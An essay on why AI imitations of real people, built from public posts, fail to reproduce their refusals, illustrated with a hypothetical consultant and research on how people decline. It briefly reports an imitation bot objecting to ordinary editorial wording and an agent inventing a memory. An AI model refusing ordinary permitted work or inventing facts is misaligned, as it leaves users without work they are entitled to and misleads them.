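# Why imitating a person's public output fails to reproduce their boundaries and refusals

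## Copying a person from what they post

An imitator is a system that produces text as a particular person would. Its builder starts with a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of writing how text tends to continue, and adds material by or about that person. Much of this material usually comes from the person's public record, meaning the posts, articles, talks and replies that anyone can read. Researchers often call the result a digital twin, while newspapers and vendors call it a double or a clone. Imitating a real person differs from simulating a group, such as rural voters, or a fictional character. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a paper on personal digital twins, points out that someone specifies the traits of a group or character from outside, whereas a real person keeps adapting and changing preferences, and the simulation has to keep up.

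Executives are uploading their writings, keynote speeches, interviews and even meetings to start-ups such as Delphi and Tavus to create AI versions of themselves, according to Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025). Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built his own double with Anthropic's model Claude, using his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. It began as a drafting aid, but Allaire thought it captured his way of thinking and writing so well that he opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can now consult the "Jeremy Allaire skill" before they bring a matter to him, as The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reported. Meta is training an animated character of Mark Zuckerberg on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on strategy, according to The Irish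 Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026).

Suppose an employee asks Allaire's double for something Allaire himself would refuse, such as his backing for a weak project or an early look at a confidential plan. The double's answer will probably sound like him, but it may not be the answer he would have given. The Straits Times mentions no mishap of this kind, and Allaire's double draws on internal messages that an outsider copying his posts would not have.

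The question is pressing because people often use a double to handle requests they no longer have the time or willingness to accept. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a popular podcast on product management, sends people who want his advice to "Lennybot", which has about 100 conversations a day. The executive coach Alisa Cohn points prospective clients who cannot afford her fee to her double. The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026) recounts that Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, trained a double on about two million words of his content for people who asked to pick his brain, but the idea did not take off. The requests that reach such doubles probably include an unusually large share that the person would decline.

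### Three ways to build an imitator

An imitator has to reproduce the person's policy, which in the study of decision-making is a rule that gives the probability of each possible response to a situation. The rule may be unwritten, and the person may be unable to state it. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for digital twins, defines the task as taking a person's history H and a new stimulus s and returning the response r that maximises P(r | H, s, θ), where θ stands for the person's underlying characteristics. A boundary is one part of the policy, a standing disposition to decline a certain kind of request, and a refusal is the response to such a request. Builders have three main ways to estimate the whole policy from H, and each takes different information from the public record.

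The easiest way to copy a person is to describe them in a prompt, the instructions that a model receives before it answers. In *PersonaTwin*, Chen, Lalor and colleagues (2025) built such descriptions from demographic, behavioural and psychometric data, using a health-care data set of more than 8,500 people. The prompt does not change the model itself. The model receives only a summary of the person's record, which omits any limit that the summariser did not notice.

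Retrieval keeps the person's past material in a searchable store. The system looks up the passages that best match each question and gives them to the model. Users can see this method at work in Delphi's doubles, which can link their answers to the relevant articles and podcasts (Fast Company, 2025). Retrieval preserves the person's exact words, but only on subjects the stored material covers. If someone has written ten essays on pharmaceutical pricing but never publicly answered an offer of work from a drug company, a search prompted by such an offer will return the essays.

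Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the person's own writing (the training data), adjusting its internal parameters to make that writing more probable. The model learns regularities such as length, vocabulary and the person's usual replies to common remarks, and it learns frequent patterns more strongly than rare ones. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) observes that post-training, which includes fine-tuning, and prompt design act on different parts of the system. A builder can combine them.

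Every such copy is built on a base model, the general-purpose language model the builder started with. Its habits come from the writing of a great many other people and from its developer's later adjustments, and they fill in whatever the person's material leaves open. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much that can be. In its experiment, models predicted a social media user's latest reply, with or without a biography of the user and up to 29 earlier replies. The researchers scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the real reply. For English-language users of X, one model scored 0.079 with no information about the user. After fine-tuning on 3,800 other users, it scored 0.207, still with no information about the user, and 0.229 with the biography and earlier replies.

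Most of that improvement, then, did not require knowing who the user was. The personal material did help with meaning, lowering the fine-tuned model's semantic distance from the real replies from 0.418 to 0.397. But a model that has learned the general style of a platform can seem to have learned the style of a person. One user answered a complaint about a needless meeting with a laughing emoji and "Story of my life". The fine-tuned model, given that user's biography and history, wrote "You should be grateful you have a job", which matches the real reply in length and register but expresses the opposite attitude. Schwager and colleagues tested small models, of about eight billion parameters, and larger ones may extract more from a history. But the data would limit a model of any size, because the researchers kept only replies that users had actually made. Remarks that someone read and chose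 not to answer are missing from both the training examples and the test.

An imitation's refusals can also come from the base model rather than the person, so a refusal does not show that the imitation has acquired the person's boundaries. In 2026 a reporter at the newsletter Platformer built an imitation of its editor, Casey Newton, on the model Claude Fable 5. The reporter used nearly six years of newsletter posts, every edit Newton had made to the reporter's articles, and almost a year of private staff chat, which is far richer material than most imitators get. Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* reports that the bot still objected when the reporter wanted to call an angry post a "dunk", which the reporter attributed to Claude's prudishness. In the staff chat, the bot's temperament was noticeably different from Newton's.

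Guesswork of this sort is expected behavior. Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* describes an agent that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made from a two-hour interview with the article's writer. The agent correctly guessed that the writer's family had dogs when the writer was a child, which the interview had not covered. It also invented a college party at which the writer fell onto a table of snacks. Joon Sung Park, who leads the work, explained that when the true information is absent, the system "will try to make its best guess". The same procedure produced both answers, and a stranger could not tell from their wording which one to believe.

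### Ana's thousand requests

Ana is a hypothetical consultant who receives 1,000 requests in one year. A request is anything that asks her to do, say, disclose or join something, such as giving a talk, taking on a client, commenting on a rival or sharing a document. She accepts 600 and declines 400.

Some of the consultant's answers leave a trace in the public record. A talk she agrees to give appears on a conference programme and perhaps in a post of her own. A talk she turns down usually appears nowhere. Suppose 30% of her acceptances leave a trace, and 2% of her refusals. These rates are made up for the example, and nobody has measured them for a real consultant.

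| Ana's answer | Requests | With a public trace | With no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 600 | 180 | 420 |
| Declined | 400 | 8 | 392 |
| Total | 1,000 | 188 | 812 |
| Declined, as a share of the total | 40% | 4.3% | 48.3% |

Refusals make up 40% of Ana's answers and 8 of her 188 traces, or 4.3%. In general, if a is the true share of refusals, and t_R and t_A are the chances that a refusal and an acceptance leave a trace, then

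share of refusals in the record = a·t_R / (a·t_R + (1 − a)·t_A)

which for Ana is 0.008 / 0.188. The odds show more plainly where the distortion comes from. Ana's real odds of refusing are 400 to 600, or 2 to 3. The odds in her record are 8 to 180, or 2 to 45. The record has divided the true odds by 15, and 15 is simply 30% over 2%.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a bigger record doesn't help. Ten years of the same habits would give 80 refusals among 1,880 traces, still 4.3%. The share would also stay the same if Ana doubled both rates by posting more about everything. A reader who knew her only from what she publishes would think she says yes to nearly everything, even though no single post was misleading.

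### The argument

The case for thinking that an imitator built from such a record will miss Ana's boundaries rests on four premises.

1. Boundaries are dispositions, and they show mainly when a request tests them.
2. The public record contains too few refusals, for reasons connected with the refusals themselves.
3. A system that copies the record reproduces this imbalance and fills the gaps from elsewhere.
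4. Inferring the person's values from the record does not close the gap without facts that the record lacks.

A disposition can exist before anything triggers it, just as glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Ana may be someone who would never work for a tobacco company, but if no tobacco company has ever asked her, her conduct so far looks the same as that of a consultant who would. The word "mainly" allows for exceptions, since people do sometimes state their limits in advance, on a contact page or in an essay. If they did so often and precisely, the argument would be much weaker.

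The reasons are the important part of the second premise. If Ana's traces were just as scarce but every answer, whether an acceptance or a refusal, had the same 18.8% chance of leaving one, the record would still hold about 188 traces. About 75 of them would be refusals, close to the true 40%. Scarcity alone makes an estimate noisy, but the estimate becomes biased when being a refusal makes an answer less likely to appear.

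The third premise contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that training on a record in which 96% of the answers are acceptances teaches a model to accept. The second is that where the record is blank, the answer comes from the base model or the builder's instructions. A cautious base model might decline often enough to offset the imbalance in the overall count, but it would decline on its developer's grounds, which may be quite different from Ana's.

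According to the fourth premise, an imitator could not derive Ana's refusals just from working out what she cares about. A family example suggests why. Landymore (2026), in *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, describes a double that the neuroscientist Sarah Baldeo made for her 15-year-old son out of their text messages and documents setting out her values and family rules. The son asked it how to persuade his mother to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago. Its answer began, "Your mom very much values new experiences." He had asked for help with persuasion, not for permission, so the episode does not show the double misjudging her limits. She may well hold the value it cited, but knowing that does not establish when her concern for the safety of a 15-year-old in a large city would outweigh it. Ana's posts also leave out facts an imitator would need, including the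 requests she received and the two trace rates. Anyone who had the rates could work back from 8 refusals to 400.

If all four premises hold, a builder who has only the public record has no good reason to expect the imitator to decline what the person would decline. The imitator might still get many cases right, because many boundaries are widely shared. Ana will not help a stranger commit fraud, and neither will most commercial models, so her imitator may refuse correctly without having learned anything about her. It may miss the limits that distinguish her from other people.

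The conclusion would not count against imitation in general, either. According to *AI YOU Town*, the agents built from interviews reproduce people's survey answers nearly as reliably as people repeat their own when asked again. Du and colleagues found that models did best at matching a person's vocabulary and opinions. On a subset of questions that involved picking the person's real response from four candidates, GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, was correct 60% of the time, compared with 66% for a majority vote of human judges. The conclusion also does not apply to builders who have more than public material, such as private correspondence that includes refusals, or a list of limits written by the person.

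Neither a matching refusal rate nor a higher rate of agreement shows that an imitator has reproduced a person's boundaries. Of 1,000 requests, Ana declined 400 and accepted 600. An imitator that declined 400 of them at random would match her refusal rate exactly. On average, though, it would accept 240 of the requests she declined and decline 240 of those she accepted, so it would agree with her 52% of the time. An imitator that accepted every request would have no boundaries, yet it would agree with her 60% of the time.

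## What counts as a refusal, a deflection and a boundary

Ana's thousand requests are already sorted into 600 acceptances and 400 refusals. A real inbox would be harder to sort, because many answers are neither a clear yes nor a clear no, and many clear refusals have no boundary behind them. Premise 1 holds that boundaries are dispositions and show mainly when a request tests them. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as a refusal, a deflection or a boundary.

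A refusal is a response communicating that the person will not do what someone asked. *Refusals in Early Modern English drama texts* (Reichl, 2018) uses a similar definition, designed to work for plays written up to two centuries apart. In that definition, one speaker proposes a future action that depends on the other's cooperation, and the other turns it down. The action can be physical, verbal or mental, so declining to answer a question is also a refusal.

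Disagreeing with a claim is different from refusing to do something. Ana can tell a client that his plan is poor and still take the job, or admire a charity and turn down a seat on its board. A post in which she attacks the tobacco industry is an opinion, not a refusal, though it may hint at how she would answer a tobacco company.

A deflection avoids a request without saying no, by joking, delaying or changing the subject. Silence is the lack of any response. Linguists often group both with refusals. The most widely used classification, which Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz published in 1990, puts jokes, silence and "I'll think about it" under "avoidance", one of eleven kinds of indirect refusal. CARLA's *Refusals*, a teaching page from the University of Minnesota, reproduces the list. For judging an imitator, it is better to separate deflections and silence from refusals,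 because someone who deflects has not committed to anything. But a joke that both sides take as a no counts as a refusal.

Someone who declines because they are unable or uninterested is really refusing, but a different offer can change their answer. If Ana cannot speak on 12 May because she will be in Lisbon, she may agree to another date. If a panel bores her, a better topic or a higher fee might persuade her. A boundary stays in place even when the offer improves in these ways. Boredom and a boundary differ only in degree, so if no ordinary fee would get Ana onto a cryptocurrency panel, her lack of interest works as a boundary, whatever she would call it.

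### How people say no

The wording of a refusal tends to hide these differences. In 1984 Anita Pomerantz and other conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk down to the tenth of a second, described how people accept and agree quickly and plainly but delay and pad their refusals and disagreements. Analysts call these delayed, padded answers "dispreferred". The term describes the form of the answer, not what the speaker wants, so even someone who badly wants to refuse will usually hesitate.

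In *Just Say No*, Kitzinger and Frith (1999) review this work and list four common ingredients of a refusal: a delay, a preface such as "well", a palliative such as a compliment or an apology, and an account (a reason or excuse). In one recording, a woman invited to dinner on Saturday pauses for 0.4 seconds, says "well", and then "it'd be great but we promised Carol already". Accounts usually plead inability rather than unwillingness, because inability offends nobody, so a reader of the transcript cannot tell whether she would have accepted an invitation for another day.

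She did not say "no", either, and Kitzinger and Frith argue that the word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a refusal. They cite a study of over 100 exchanges in Scottish homes in which parents turned down many of their four-year-olds' requests without saying "no". Even a yes can be heard as a refusal. In another recording, one person asks another to make a phone call, gets a flat "yeah", and answers "please", as if the reply had been no. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* reports that a bare "no" made up 25% of the dispreferred responses in a collection of Dutch telephone calls. If Ana's refusals followed that pattern, 100 of the 400 would be a plain "no". That is only a rough guide, since she answers most people in writing, not by phone.

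Kitzinger and Frith were criticising rape-prevention courses that taught young women to "just say no". They argued that men who claim not to understand a softened refusal are claiming ignorance of conventions they use themselves. Their own evidence came from focus groups in which 58 female school and university students talked about refusing, not from recordings of actual refusals. The review also concedes that analysts cannot read intentions from a transcript and can show only that the other person reacted as if to a refusal. A reader of Ana's emails could often use the same method to establish that she had refused, but not that a boundary was the reason.

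Timing carries much of the meaning in speech, but not reliably. In English conversation, about two-thirds of responses that came after 700 milliseconds or more were dispreferred. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* adds that a long gap makes a hedged answer more likely, whether that answer is a rejection or a "yes, but". Emmendorfer and Holler (2025) found in *Facial signals shape predictions about the nature of upcoming conversational responses* that facial signals also influence what sort of answer listeners expect. A written post records neither the timing nor the facial signals.

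Without those cues only the words remain, and linguists differ on how much the words convey. In 1987 Takahashi and Beebe, in *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*, classed expressions such as "I would like to" as adjuncts, which do not amount to a refusal when they stand alone. Kitzinger and Frith, however, describe a guest who responds to a lunch invitation with a short pause, then only a compliment and an "um", and the host at once asks whether she has other plans. They say that people generally hear this kind of compliment as a refusal in itself, especially after a brief silence. Takahashi and Beebe also describe a refusal that was misread. President Nixon asked the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, to restrict fabric exports, and Sato replied with a phrase that translates literally as "I'll take care of it". From a Japanese politician this was a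 polite refusal, and Nixon was furious when nothing happened.

Much of what linguists know about refusals comes from questionnaires. Takahashi and Beebe gave 80 Japanese and American participants 12 written situations, each with a blank that only a refusal would fit. The people making the requests ranked above, below or level with the participant. An earlier study by the same group had found that Japanese speakers express regret more often than Americans to people of higher status, and less often to people of lower status. The method suits questions about wording, though *Eliciting Refusals* (2003) warns that people's intuitions about what they say are a poor guide to what they actually say. The questionnaire cannot show whether participants would have refused at all, because it requires them to refuse.

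Refusals are laborious to find in existing text because they have no fixed form that a computer can search for. Reichl had to read ten comedies closely to collect 284 exchanges that contained a refusal. A builder who searches Ana's posts for "no" or "I declined" would miss some of the few refusals they contain.

### How a chatbot says no

Language models refuse in a different style. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the answers in three layers. The first layer records whether the model did what the user asked. The researchers judged this by the output alone, because a model may announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. If the model did not comply, the second layer records the reason it gave (none, inability, the developer's policy or ethics). The third records whether the refusal was explicit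 ("I can't help with that") or implicit ("I don't feel comfortable"), and which of 11 additions it included, such as an apology, a hedge, criticism of the request or an offer of something else. In theory, this allows 4 × 2 × 2¹¹, or 16,384, kinds of refusal, though many would make no sense.

The models used a narrow part of this range. Of their refusals, 90% were explicit and none contained a hedge. Most (70%) gave an ethical reason, while 23% gave no reason. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, and in 0 to 4% by early 2026.

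Li and colleagues contrast this with the softened refusals that linguists have found in people. The comparison is not quite fair, because the human studies mostly concern dinners, favours and pay rises, and a person asked to help with a violent crime might also be blunt. But the mismatch can help show where an imitator's refusal came from. Most of what Ana declines is harmless, so if an imitator turns down an invitation on ethical grounds she has never expressed, it is probably giving a safety refusal, based on what the developer trained the model to treat as harmful.

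### Why a boundary is counterfactual

A boundary is a disposition, like the solubility of sugar. Calling sugar soluble means, roughly, that it would dissolve if someone put it in water, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this close link between dispositions and "would" statements. If d(r, s, c) is the probability that Ana would decline request r from person s in circumstances c, then she has a boundary where d stays close to 1 for a whole kind of request, across most people who might ask and most ordinary circumstances. Her year supplies 1,000 answers, each for one combination of r, s and c, but the boundary also covers combinations that nobody has tried.

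Many boundaries have a threshold. Suppose Ana gives unpaid talks near home but not far away. If she accepted one an hour away and declined one four hours away, her limit is between one and four hours. Someone who knows only about the acceptance can conclude only that her limit is at least an hour.

People also differ in how much persistence it takes to make them give way. In the comedies from 1720 to 1760 that Reichl read, about three-quarters of first refusals met at least one further attempt at persuasion, and a fifth met five or more, though stage characters are presumably more stubborn than consultants. A person who gives way at the second attempt has a different limit from one who never does, but a record of only their first answers would not show the difference.

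The "would" statement is only an approximation, and it can fail when a disposition is masked or mimicked. A mask blocks the effect of a disposition without removing it. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison, which is disposed to kill, although someone who swallows it and then takes the antidote may live. A mimicker produces the effect where the disposition is absent. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, lists both among the problems that any analysis has to handle, along with the fact that dispositions come in degrees. A person can therefore accept a request despite having a boundary against it, or refuse one without having such a boundary.

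### Four of Ana's answers

If Ana leaves one message unanswered, that isn't enough to show a boundary. Beebe's classification counts doing nothing as a way to refuse, which makes sense face to face, where both people know that she heard. Online, the message may have gone to a spam folder. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, a study of video recordings from eight cultures, found differences in how often people ignore even small requests, such as one to pass a utensil, so the meaning of silence also depends on the culture. But if Ana answers most people within a day and has ignored all nine gambling companies that wrote to her, her silence very likely reflects a boundary.

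When she answers another request with "maybe next month", the wording makes her reply a deflection. Kitzinger and Frith would expect many listeners to hear a no, but a busy consultant might mean exactly what she wrote. The likelihood that she is refusing also depends on custom. In the role-plays described in *The pragmatics of refusals in English and Japanese*, Japanese participants often implied a refusal by postponing, while Americans frequently proposed another plan. The best evidence is how she replies when the person writes again a month later. A third postponement would show that she is refusing, although the reason could still be her workload.

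Ana declines a stranger's request to comment on a draft report, then comments on a friend's. She may comment on drafts only for people she knows, in which case she would help other friends too. Or she may object to unpaid work in general, but her friendship kept her from acting on the objection. In that case she agreed reluctantly, and she would refuse a larger favour or a less close friend. Both explanations fit the two answers she gave. Under either one, an imitator has to know who is asking, and a public post about the friend's report would probably not mention the stranger.

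In the last case, Ana declines a podcast because she is tired. This is a refusal but not a boundary, since she would have accepted the same invitation on Monday, though it can look like a boundary from outside. One such refusal hardly matters among 400, but if it is one of the 8 that left a public trace, it makes up an eighth of everything an imitator can learn about what she turns down.

### Limits that people announce

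One objection to premise 1 is that people often announce their limits. If someone writes "I don't discuss my children" on their profile page, readers know about the boundary before anyone has asked, and an imitator can follow it at once.

The premise that imitating a person's public output fails to reproduce their boundaries is too strong for limits they state clearly. Suppose Ana declined 400 of 1,000 requests, and her website states a rule that covers 100 of those 400 and none of the requests she accepted. An imitator that applied the rule perfectly and agreed to everything else would match her on 700 requests, compared with 600 for one that always agreed. The rule would also let it give Ana's answer to people who had never asked her before.

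The other 300 refusals would still be missing, and the rule itself needs interpretation. "I don't discuss my children" might or might not rule out a question about parental leave, or about a grown-up daughter who runs a rival firm. Ana might make an exception for an old friend's podcast. She may also have written the sentence ten years ago and relaxed since. The rule gives the subject but not the threshold for refusing, the exceptions or the range of people it applies to. Her responses to actual requests reveal those details.

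A stated rule may not reflect how the speaker is disposed to act. CARLA lists "I never do business with friends", a statement of principle, among the indirect ways to refuse. Someone can say it to spare one friend's feelings and go into business with another the following year. Still, a rule that Ana posts in advance, when she has no one to let down gently, is better evidence of her disposition than one she gives during an awkward conversation.

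### Rate, selection and wording

An imitator could reproduce the rate of Ana's refusals (how often she declines), their selection (which requests she declines) or their wording (how she declines). Li and colleagues measured all three for language models. On average, the models failed to comply with 77% of the prompts. Their selection shows in the difference between categories, with 95% for violent crimes and 47% for specialised advice. Their wording was explicit and unhedged.

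An imitator that declines exactly the requests a person declined also matches their refusal rate on the same set of requests. An imperfect imitator can come closer to the right rate while agreeing with the person on fewer requests. Ana declined 400 of 1,000 requests. An imitator that declines 300 of those 400 and accepts everything else has a refusal rate of 30% instead of 40%, and it agrees with her on 900 requests. A second imitator that declines the same 300 plus 100 that she accepted matches her 40% rate but agrees with her on only 800 requests.

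Ana's refusal rate also depends on who writes to her. In the recordings from eight cultures, small requests mostly succeeded, so someone who received only small requests would rarely refuse. If the requests that Ana turns down doubled next year while the rest stayed the same, she would decline 800 out of 1,400, or 57%, even though she hadn't changed. A builder who sets an imitator to decline 40% of the time is copying a rate that depends on the requests she received in one year.

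Wording is probably the easiest of the three to get right. A base model could write a plausible refusal for Ana without having seen one of hers, because so many people use the same pattern of delay, compliment and excuse. A few examples would supply her favourite phrases. But matching her wording indicates little about whether she would refuse. In Takahashi and Beebe's questionnaires, all 80 participants were asked to refuse requests, and they did so in their own words, though some of them might have accepted those requests.

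## Why public posts show so few refusals

In Ana's invented year, 180 of her 600 acceptances leave a public trace, but only 8 of her 400 refusals do. Premise 2 is that real records are lopsided in the same way, for reasons connected with the refusals themselves. The evidence can be lost at five points: nobody makes the request, it arrives in private, the person doesn't answer, they start a public post about it and give up, or they post something and delete it later.

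Each of these filters makes the record smaller, but a filter distorts the record only if it removes refusals at a higher rate than acceptances, because only the ratio of the two trace rates matters. Modest differences multiply across filters. Three successive filters that each let acceptances through 2.5 times as often as refusals would produce a ratio of almost 16, slightly more than Ana's 15.

### Requests that never come, or come in private

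People tend not to ask for what they expect someone to refuse. If Ana has written two articles against tobacco, most tobacco companies will look for another consultant, so nobody may ever test one of her firmest boundaries. Suppose 100 companies didn't write to her because they expected her to refuse. If they had written, she would have declined 500 requests out of 1,100 (45%) instead of 400 out of 1,000 (40%). Shy people also hold back requests that she would have granted, but expecting a refusal is probably a more common reason for not asking. Even her private email has no record of the requests that people never sent.

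Most requests that reach a consultant such as Ana come by email or phone, so the public doesn't see her reply. An acceptance usually becomes known anyway, because it leads to an event that other people announce and photograph. When Ana declines a speaking invitation, the organiser would rather not reveal that the eventual speaker was the second choice, and she doesn't want to embarrass either of them. If a prospective client described a confidential project when making an offer, she may be unable to mention the offer at all.

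British honours are an unusually clear case because the government asks people in confidence whether they would accept a knighthood or a lesser award, and publishes the names of those who receive one. In Hansard (2003), the official report of Parliament, the prime minister says that about 2% refuse each year and that they may decide whether to tell anyone. (This is the share of offers refused, unlike Ana's 2%, which is the share of refusals that become public.) Almost 18,500 people received honours between January 1997 and December 2003, so at that rate nearly 400 declined one. In 2012 the Cabinet Office had to release the names of 277 people, all dead by then, who had refused honours between 1951 and 1999. According to Channel 4 (2012), the painter L. S. Lowry had turned down five, including a knighthood in 1968, and that refusal was not officially confirmed until 44 years later.

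The next filter is silence, which replaces refusals much more often than acceptances. Someone who accepts usually has to reply, if only to settle the date, while someone who ignores an invitation gets the same result as someone who declines it, with less effort and awkwardness. For simplicity, Ana answers everyone in the table. If she had ignored 100 of the requests she declined, and the trace rates had stayed the same, her record would contain 6 refusals among 186 traces, or 3.2%.

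### Drafts that nobody posts

People abandon much of what they start to write. Das and Kramer, working at Facebook, measured how often this happened among 3.9 million English-speaking users in the United States and Britain over 17 days in July 2012 (*Self-Censorship on Facebook*, 2013). They counted a post or comment as censored if the user typed at least five characters and did not share the text within ten minutes. The software recorded that someone had typed but did not record the text.

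Of these users, 71% held back something at least once. They held back 33% of posts and 13% of comments. The rate was 38% for posts to groups, 34% for status updates, and 25% for posts on a friend's page. Das and Kramer suggest that users hesitate when they cannot tell who will read a post, as with a status update, or when they doubt that it fits a group's narrow subject.

Das and Kramer did not collect the text of abandoned drafts, so their results cannot show whether people drop drafts that refuse a request more often than drafts that agree to one, and premise 2 depends on that difference. They also warn that false positives probably inflate their rates. For example, a user who left to answer the door and posted twenty minutes later would count as having censored the post. On the other hand, the method misses everything that people decided against before they started typing.

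In a much smaller study that did look at content, *The Post that Wasn't*, Sleeper, Balebako and colleagues (2013) asked 18 Facebook users to text them for a week about anything they considered posting but didn't. They then discussed 122 of these unshared items with the participants, along with 83 items the participants had shared. Personal opinions made up 27% of the unshared items and 13% of the shared ones, while birthday wishes and similar pleasantries made up 11% and 22%. Unshared news about the participants' own lives was often negative, while the news they shared was relatively positive or neutral. One participant didn't post her disapproval of a tattoo her brother-in-law was planning because he would not have liked the post.

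Participants most often held back a post because it did not fit how they wanted to appear (34% of items). Fear of an argument, fear of giving offence, fear of being boring and inconvenience each accounted for about 20%, and some items had more than one reason. Worries about appearance, arguments and offence apply far more to "I turned down this client" than to "I'm speaking in Leeds on Friday", so the study gives some support to the idea that people are more likely to hold back refusals than announcements. The support is weak because Sleeper and colleagues deliberately chose people who often held back, and present their numbers as illustrations.

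In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) studied opinions rather than requests, surveying 390 American social media users and interviewing 20 of them. On average, participants agreed that their public and private opinions differed and that they tended to conform in public. Those who had larger audiences and felt less supported were more likely to stay silent. One participant, afraid of being called antisemitic, had posted mild remarks about Palestine instead of calling for a ceasefire.

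In the same survey, however, 29% of participants said they amplified their opinions online, so a public record can make someone look firmer than they are. Participants were less willing overall to post about the most divisive subjects, but within each subject, those who thought it more divisive were slightly more willing to post their true opinion. Fear of argument probably keeps many people from posting refusals, though people who enjoy arguing probably post a few.

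### Several audiences at once

*The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), by the sociologist Erving Goffman, helps explain why a refusal is harder to post than an acceptance. Goffman compared social life to a performance in which people manage the impression they make on whoever is present and behave differently in front of different groups. Ana may be blunt with her business partner and gracious to clients. Her public posts are mostly a performance for possible clients, who would like to think she is available.

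Alice Marwick and danah boyd found in a 2010 article that Twitter users could not keep their audiences separate. Friends, colleagues and strangers all read the same post, so the writer has to imagine an audience and often leaves out whatever might bother part of it. If Ana posted that she had turned down a bank, some friends might cheer, but her other financial clients might worry and the banker who had approached her might feel humiliated. A young man quoted in Index on Censorship's *UK's Gen Z are increasingly censoring themselves online* (2026) avoids writing comments because a future employer might see them, though he feels comfortable among his friends.

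In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran describes preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of social pressure. This can add insincere agreement to the public record as well as keep sincere refusals out of it. If all of Ana's colleagues have publicly joined a campaign, she may post that she is joining too, although she would have declined a private invitation. An imitator that learned from her post would wrongly infer that she wanted to join, even though she wrote the post herself.

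### Posts that disappear

Finally, people delete some of their public posts, though there is little evidence about which ones. A curt refusal seems more likely than a talk announcement to cause regret or draw a complaint, so it may be deleted more often. But people also delete acceptances, for instance after learning that an event's sponsor is a fraud.

Deletion may remove only a small share of posts, at least in the short run. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans for *Whose Values?*, a study of the values that posts express. Of 151,740 distinct posts in English, they had to discard 1.3% because they had been deleted. The share lost over several years is presumably larger, and the sample contains the posts X showed these users, not any one person's complete output.

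*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a research summary from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that some interviewees preferred Instagram Stories, which have a limited lifespan, to permanent posts. In Ofcom's larger survey, 49% of adults worried that their posts might cause them problems later, up from 43% a year earlier. The survey also found that 49% of adult social media users post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024, although Ofcom changed its method and treats the trend as only indicative. When people post less, an imitator has less to learn from, but the proportion of refusals changes only if people become more cautious about some posts than others.

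### The reasons behind an action

Even a complete list of Ana's answers would leave out why she gave them. Kim and Boggust (2026) argue in *What People Almost Did*, a position paper with no experiment, that simulations of people generally have this weakness. Researchers usually test a simulation for "behavioral fit", meaning whether it does what the real people did. Kim and Boggust describe three ways a simulation could pass that test and still be wrong about the people.

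First, public posts don't show why someone did not act. A citizen who stays home from a protest for fear of losing a job leaves the same record as a neighbour who never considered going. In Ana's posts, a tobacco company she ignored on principle would look the same as a message she never noticed.

The second reason is that actions are ambiguous. A junior employee may endorse a plan because disagreement seems dangerous, while a senior colleague endorses it because it is good. One motive can also lead to different actions. Worries about privacy make some teenagers withdraw and others share too much. Readers may disagree about what a post expresses, too. When Epstein and colleagues asked 1,079 people which basic values they saw in a set of posts, agreement was low.

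Third, the rate at which people post on a platform can stay level for years while the people who post, and their reasons, change. One person's reasons for refusing can also change while their refusal rate stays level. Suppose Ana declines 400 of 1,000 requests in each of two years. In the first year, she declines 300 for lack of time and 100 on principle. Then she hires an assistant, takes on more work and becomes choosier, and in the second year she declines 100 for lack of time and 300 on principle. Her refusal rate is 40% in both years, but offering her a later deadline would change far more of her answers in the first year than in the second.

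Kim and Boggust want researchers to record the situation, the reasoning and the action together, and to check the simulated reasoning against what members of the simulated group say about their own. They call a match "representational adequacy" and admit that nobody yet knows how to measure it well. A language model can write a fluent explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer, and people have only partial access to their own reasons.

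They accept behavioural fit as a sufficient test for a simulation used only to predict. A double of Ana can predict her answers without access to her reasons when the requests are just like those she has already answered, but it may need them for other requests. If a tobacco company offers her a more relaxed schedule, the right prediction depends on whether she turned down the last tobacco offer because of the schedule or because of the tobacco.

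### Refusals that people do make in public

People sometimes refuse things in public. They publish a contact policy, sign an open letter, resign with a statement to the press, block a stranger or answer a public request with a curt no. If these refusals were common and resembled private ones, Premise 2 would be doubtful.

Mathematicians' boycott of the scientific publisher Elsevier shows how selectively public posts can record refusals. Timothy Gowers had quietly refused to work with Elsevier for years before he announced it in a 2012 blog post. An imitator built a year earlier from his public writing might have found no sign of this boundary. Gowers also proposed a website where others could sign their names. Techdirt's *Will Academics' Boycott Of Elsevier Be The Tipping Point For Open Access* quotes his reasoning that some people would take a stand if they saw many others doing so, and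 that a list would make the stand public. The list was meant to persuade people, and few private refusals have that purpose.

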